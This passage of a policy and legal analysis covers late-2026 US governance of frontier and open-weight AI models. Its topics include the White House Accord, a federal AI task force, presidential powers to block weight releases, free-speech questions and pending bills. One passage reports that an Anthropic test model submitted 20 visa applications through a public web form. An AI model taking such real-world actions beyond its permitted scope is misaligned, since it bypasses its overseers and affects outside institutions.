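Calling the review "licensing" overstates what this record shows. There is no public case of officials using it to refuse a release, and GPT-5.6 reached the public in two weeks. But OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic in September, did not act entirely voluntarily, since both companies had reason to fear government powers unrelated to the June order. This evidence covers only two closed developers and comes mostly from before the August framework.

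### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". The accord has no penalties for breaking it and does not require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

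Each company promised four layers of control. The published wording, much of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models" and does not mention open weights. Nvidia and Meta both publish weights, so it matters what each promise could mean for a model that anyone can download.

| Layer | What the company promises | Application to an open-weight model |
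|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | Possible in training and on the company's own service, but not on downloaded copies |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Can correct the next version, but not copies already downloaded |
| External auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the controls work | Most useful before publication |
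| Independent board committee | To oversee the teams and auditors and make sure that problems are fixed | Could insist on repairs before publication |

If Nvidia or Meta built a frontier model and published its weights, the Accord would therefore cover the training and the decision to publish, but very little after publication. It would not require a government test or a waiting period before release. As with the August framework, companies could disagree about which models are at the frontier. Amazon, whose Ergo is among the strongest American open-weight models, did not sign.

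Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the Accord to the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. The law firm sees the Accord as a move towards lighter regulation after the June order. But the six companies also signed a statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The Super Intelligence Force

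On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

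The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter and commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The inclusion of biosecurity matters for open weights because the June order's benchmark leaves biology out.

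The task force made its first demand before that meeting. Anthropic had told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them. On 9 October the task force said developers must report and repair such incidents, and described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. It specified no means of enforcement and no penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

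Eight days later, Clayton was still discussing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports. The demand of 9 October therefore does not look like a new legal duty, but it is a request that companies would be unwise to ignore, particularly since Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat".

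Incident reporting would work poorly for open-weight models, because developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies. Clayton also said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was discussing companies' autonomous systems and did not say whether this applies to published weights. If it does, Meta or Nvidia could be responsible for hacking by people they had never dealt with, which would be a much heavier burden than a 30-day test.

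Officials say they mainly want to enforce existing laws. Kupor told CNBC that developers must test products before release and that the government would not simply take their word for it, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Ferguson's FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. Legal experts question how far this approach can go because product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

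A clear statement of which laws apply would help. Michael promised on 4 November that the task force would publish one "in the next week or two", but it is unclear whether it did. Such a statement would be especially useful to open-weight developers, since it might show whether officials think they remain liable for a model after somebody has downloaded and changed it.

On 3 December the task force met the Accord's signatories and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

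- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. Outsiders can now at least see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But Stan points out that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired at the end of December could hardly have examined much before the board committee met in January. None of the dates concerns publishing weights.

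### What including open-weight models would mean for the policy

Extending the review would serve some aims of the hands-off policy. The administration wants to learn of dangers in frontier models early, and it would learn more if the review covered the strongest open-weight models. It also wants American open models to become world standards, and an independent test might reassure a bank or a foreign government choosing between an American model and a Chinese one. If Michael is right about Congress, a credible review could also weaken the case for a strict law after the next serious incident.

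Extending voluntary review to open-weight models would be in tension with the Action Plan's promise to let developers choose between open and closed release. A test alone would interfere with that choice only slightly. The greater risk is that officials would ask open-weight developers to limit access to a new model, as they asked OpenAI in June. OpenAI could limit GPT-5.6 to 20 approved customers for two weeks and still sell the same product afterwards. An open-weight developer that received the same request would have to keep its weights private for as long as the limit lasted, so officials would in effect be asking it to run a closed model.

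Delay also conflicts with the aim of beating China. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

Some of these companies would be more exposed to pressure than others. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its most advanced chips abroad, which gives officials leverage over it, but Jensen Huang also has unusually good access to Trump. A start-up might not need export licences, but it might also lack that access. Without published rules, the treatment of an open-weight release could depend on who made it.

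Officials could bring the programme closer to the hands-off policy by promising in writing that a developer may publish its model when the test period ends, whatever the result, and that refusing a test will not affect export licences or contracts. But the government would then have no formal way to respond to a dangerous result, which is the weakness that supporters of stronger rules criticise.

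Trump's statements in autumn 2026 do not show which way the policy is heading. He repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, and in September he dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". He then signed an Accord that mentions possible future laws and created a task force whose leaders talk about compulsory reporting and enforcement.

Trump may still oppose regulation and be using voluntary agreements to keep Congress from imposing it. The lack of penalties and his praise of self-policing fit this reading, which suggests that the exemption for open-weight models will last. Or he may be moving slowly towards oversight in response to incidents. In that case, the Accord and the December deadlines are early steps, and review will probably extend to open-weight models.

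A third reading fits the government's conduct in 2026 better than either of these, namely that the administration dislikes general rules but is willing to intervene with particular companies, often privately, and to change its mind within weeks. This may be the least comfortable possibility for open-weight developers, because officials could leave the formal exemption in place and still ask a company, shortly before a release, to hold back its weights.

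## What the president can require without Congress

If a company refused officials' request to hold back its weights, they would need legal authority to make it comply. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot create that authority. It binds a private company only where a statute, contract or licence already gives the government power over that company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills by order, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A later president can also easily revoke an order, as Trump did with Biden's order on his first day back in office.

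The June order gives no power over developers, so officials would have to rely on other laws. To see how far those laws reach, suppose that an American start-up with no government contracts has trained a model that would pass the NSA's threshold. The company has declined the review and will upload the weights to a public site on Friday. Officials believe that the model can build working attacks on hospital software.

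### The Defense Production Act

Biden's reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, and a president could use it again. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the Act. Officials could therefore ask the start-up how it trained the model, who holds the weights and what its own tests found. The questions would have to relate to the Act's purpose, and the power lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

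A company that has to answer the government's questions does not have to delay releasing a model. The start-up could file its report and publish its model the same afternoon, as it could have under Biden.

Another part of the Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Officials might try to use a priority order to buy early access to the model, but that would not stop the start-up from publishing it. They might also argue that the power to allocate includes a power to withhold. That would be a bold reading, since Congress wrote the provision for scarce goods such as steel, and the model is a file that anyone can copy.

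Courts would probably want clearer authorization from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the major questions doctrine to apply to any system for approving AI models. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

### Export controls

Export law gives the government its best chance of stopping the upload. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic were harder to justify because they covered people who only used a model on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that these users receive answers but never see the weights, so Commerce could not easily call their access an export. The start-up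 would lack that defence, because anyone abroad who downloaded its files would receive the weights themselves.

But the start-up would have another defence, because section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes "published" technology and software. Technology and software count as published when they are made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, including by posting files on a public website.

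Commerce applied the same exclusion when it first put model weights on its control list. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The entry "does not control the model weights of any AI model that has been 'published'", according to the text reproduced in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review, while Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the entry as currently unenforced. Under either account, the entry would not help officials against an open-weight release.

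Because the start-up's weights are still private on Thursday, Commerce could argue that the exclusion covers only files already published, so the upload itself needs a licence. It could send the start-up an "is informed" letter, the kind of private order it sent to Anthropic, which takes effect at once. The start-up would reply that publishing a file is what takes it outside the rules. The regulations favour the start-up, because Commerce has written specific exceptions to the exclusion where it wanted to control published files. One covers certain encryption software. Another, in force since 2020, covers files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

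Commerce could write a similar exception for weights above some level of capability. It could act quickly, since Congress exempted export rules from the usual requirement for public comment. Congress also exempted these rules from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging agencies in court, so the start-up would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

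A letter also needs a legal reason. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, according to Harvard Law Review, but it applied to all foreign nationals. A restriction on public uploads would also reach further than the rule, because Commerce could not keep a public model from Chinese military intelligence without keeping it from everyone else.

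Sanctions law looks even less promising. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many foreign transactions in an emergency, but Congress excluded "informational materials" from that power, whatever their format. The start-up would argue that a published file of numbers counts as informational material.

### Supply-chain rules and procurement

A 2019 order on information technology lets the Commerce Department block transactions that involve foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review points out that its purpose was to control imports, so it is a poor fit for an American company's own model. The order might matter if the start-up had built on Chinese weights, but Commerce would still have to show that the Chinese developer's involvement created the risk.

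The Pentagon can also designate a company as a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic. Rozenshtein called that step legally dubious, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a divided federal appeals court upheld it in September 2026. A designation limits what the government and its contractors buy, but it does not prohibit the company from publishing anything. The start-up also has no government sales to lose.

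Contracts give officials more control if they act early. A department that supplied the start-up with computing time could require a test before release. A research grant could carry the same condition. But the government may not use its money to control speech outside the programme it funds, a limit the Supreme Court applied in 2013 to health groups receiving federal aid.

### Consumer protection and computer crime

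The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. If the start-up advertised its model as safe while its own tests showed otherwise, the agency could call that deception. A start-up that openly described the danger would be harder to accuse.

To bring an unfairness case, the FTC would have to show that substantial injury was likely, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. The hospital's patients would not be the start-up's customers, and a stranger using the model would have harmed them. The benefits of open weights would also count in the company's favour. The FTC would normally have to go to court to stop the release by Friday.

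Computer-crime law mostly targets people who carry out attacks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who intentionally breaks into a computer, or who knowingly transmits code and thereby "intentionally causes damage". A developer who publishes a general-purpose model does not usually intend a particular attack. Prosecutors could charge a developer who meant to help a criminal, but knowing that some downloader might misuse the model would probably not be enough. Trump also directed prosecutors towards users in section 4 of the June order, which told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers.

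Officials therefore have several ways to learn about the model and pressure the company, but no power that clearly lets them stop the upload. An export letter is the most likely to stop it in practice, because a small company might obey the letter rather than risk prosecution under a disputed reading of the law.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any attempt to stop the upload would also raise a question under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that prevent speech before it happens.

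The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 but stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion to hear the case again, the government relaxed its rules, and the Supreme Court never considered the question. Mark and Scher note that the case set no binding precedent.

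Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. The court said judges must also weigh what code does, and sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

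A year later, the Second Circuit went further in the government's favor. It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea in it.

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They rely on the difference between source code and object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Object code conveys almost nothing to a human reader. Weights seem even further from ordinary speech, since no person wrote them and nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument.

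There is also a reasonable case that publishing weights is protected speech. Researchers publish weights for other researchers, who study them to learn how models reason, so the files carry information between people. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Material has not usually lost protection because people need tools to read it. Films on disc are protected, for example, although nobody can watch them without a player.

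Even if weights are speech, a rule on selling access would be easier to defend than a rule against publishing. Selling access is a continuing service, and governments routinely regulate services. Officials can ask a seller to add filters, check customers or exclude certain uses, and it can still tell the public everything it knows about the model. A rule against publishing has no milder form, because a file is either public or not. It also prevents the public from receiving the file, and courts have recognised a right to receive information.

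The government's best answer is that the harm cannot be undone. If a court wrongly allowed the start-up to upload the model, it could not correct its mistake, as it could if it had wrongly delayed the upload for a month. Mark and Scher say that to ban the publication of research, officials would have to show a threat that is direct, immediate and irreparable. The harm from an open-weight release may be irreparable, but it is less direct, since it depends on a criminal downloading the model and using it.

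Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a system that approves models before release, provided it has proper procedures. The Supreme Court set out such procedures in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go promptly to court. Judges have also insisted on clear standards for permits. A mandatory version of the current review would have trouble meeting that requirement because its threshold is secret.

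No court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. The dispute over Anthropic's models led to at least one lawsuit, filed by the company Legion Legaltech on 23 June, which argued, among other things, that the models were informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on that point. The case also concerned hosted models rather than published weights.

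### What the federal bills would add

Congress could give officials the power they lack and limit how they use it. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four other members. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on richer companies.

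| Developer | Main duties under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report on the model no later than its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register with Commerce and hire a yearly auditor |
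| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The bill never uses the term "open-weight", but its definitions fit open release well. Deploying a model includes making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The bill gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that hosted a model and later published its weights would generally have to file a second report.

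The start-up would probably fall into the lowest tier. It would have to publish any risk assessments it had made, but it could do so when it uploaded the model. The bill would not require it to submit to a test.

Commerce could stop the upload with an emergency order if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the start-up could ask for a hearing at which Commerce would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only after a new finding. The start-up could then go to the federal district court in Washington. No court could suspend the first order before a final one was issued, except on a constitutional claim.

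An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Once the weights were public, the order would not stop unconnected people from using their copies. For open-weight models, this power would matter mostly in the days before release, when Commerce may know nothing about the model.

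The definition of catastrophic risk does not settle how to treat marginal risk. It covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which might exclude help people can already get from a downloadable model. But a separate exception for public information applies only when the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A company could cite the first passage to defend a release that only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Commerce could respond by citing the second.

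Another weakness is that Commerce could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. If the start-up had trained its model with fewer operations than that, the model could pass the NSA's test of hacking ability and still fall outside the whole bill.

The sponsors also tried to limit the president. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another export letter on those grounds would be unenforceable, but officials might still claim a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

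The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is much closer to a compulsory version of the current review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to examine chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as hacking. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

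Other bills would affect open weights in less obvious ways. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their advanced systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Nobody can keep that ability once a model's weights are published, so without an exception the requirement could amount to a ban on publishing covered models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed prohibiting software meant to bypass AI safety controls. That ban would target people who strip a model's safeguards, not the original developer. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act names open-weight models, but only Chinese ones on government devices and in software that agencies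 buy.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have discussed a duty to take reasonable care, with the Commerce Secretary able to send in government auditors to check compliance. They also considered involving federal courts when the government wants to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

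### State laws

States do not need the president's permission to regulate developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, all using the 10^26 threshold, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, describes the state rules as duties on governance, transparency and incident reporting. California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying and modification, so the definition covers open weights. None of the three laws would require the start-up to pass a state test.

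The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. After Trump's December 2025 order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Justice Department has to persuade judges to block the laws, and it has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

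Only Congress can override the states directly, and it has repeatedly declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to include a ban in the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June 2026, would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build models. The FRONTIER Act drops the time limit but is narrower, covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets.

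### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. The current bills expire with the old Congress, so members will have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. According to Lau and colleagues, by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

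Trump is the larger obstacle to legislation. He said in September that existing powers were enough, which Reuters took to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even one that Trump accepted would need four Republican votes there.

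Some Republicans do support parts of the agenda. They have co-sponsored each of the three main House bills on frontier models, and more than two dozen House members have joined a cross-party caucus on AI safety. Congress could pass a law after a serious incident or as part of a bargain over state laws, which the administration badly wants to override. Otherwise the states may well act first, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

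### Voluntary review, mandatory testing and licensing

Lawmakers who want to go further than the June order can choose between designs that differ mainly in what happens if the government objects to a release or does nothing. Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases is closest to licensing, and Mark and Scher offer the regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as models for it.

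| Design | Who is covered | What follows a bad result | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review (June order and August framework) | Developers of closed frontier models that choose to take part | The developer decides | Nobody has a right to enforce the order, and there is no formal refusal to appeal |
| Mandatory testing (American AI Security Act) | Developers of models that Commerce defines as covered | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release | The developer, under ordinary administrative law unless Congress provided otherwise |
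| Licensing (as for aircraft or medicines) | Everyone in the licensed class | No release until the regulator approves | An applicant that the regulator refuses |

The American AI Security Act is partly a licensing bill, because a developer that rejects the NSA's advice generally may not release its model. If the government doesn't respond, however, the developer may release the model under Gottheimer's plan but not under a true licence. An understaffed regulator could therefore keep a start-up waiting indefinitely under licensing. Under Gottheimer's plan, an understaffed NSA would let a dangerous model through once its deadline passed, and a release of open weights could not be undone.

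Congress could also require the test and let the developer decide whether to publish. This option would best fit the Action Plan's promise on open release and raise the fewest free-speech problems, since the government would delay publication but never forbid it. A start-up determined to publish a dangerous model could still do so, but officials would know it was coming, which they cannot count on now, and hospitals would have up to a month to prepare.

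If Congress wants a power to block open weights, the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act is a better starting point than a general licence. The order requires a specific finding, expires unless Commerce renews it, and puts the burden of proof on the government. But Commerce would need a way to learn about the model in time, such as a mandatory test for models with dangerous abilities, and the start-up would need a court that could hear its case within days instead of after a final order.
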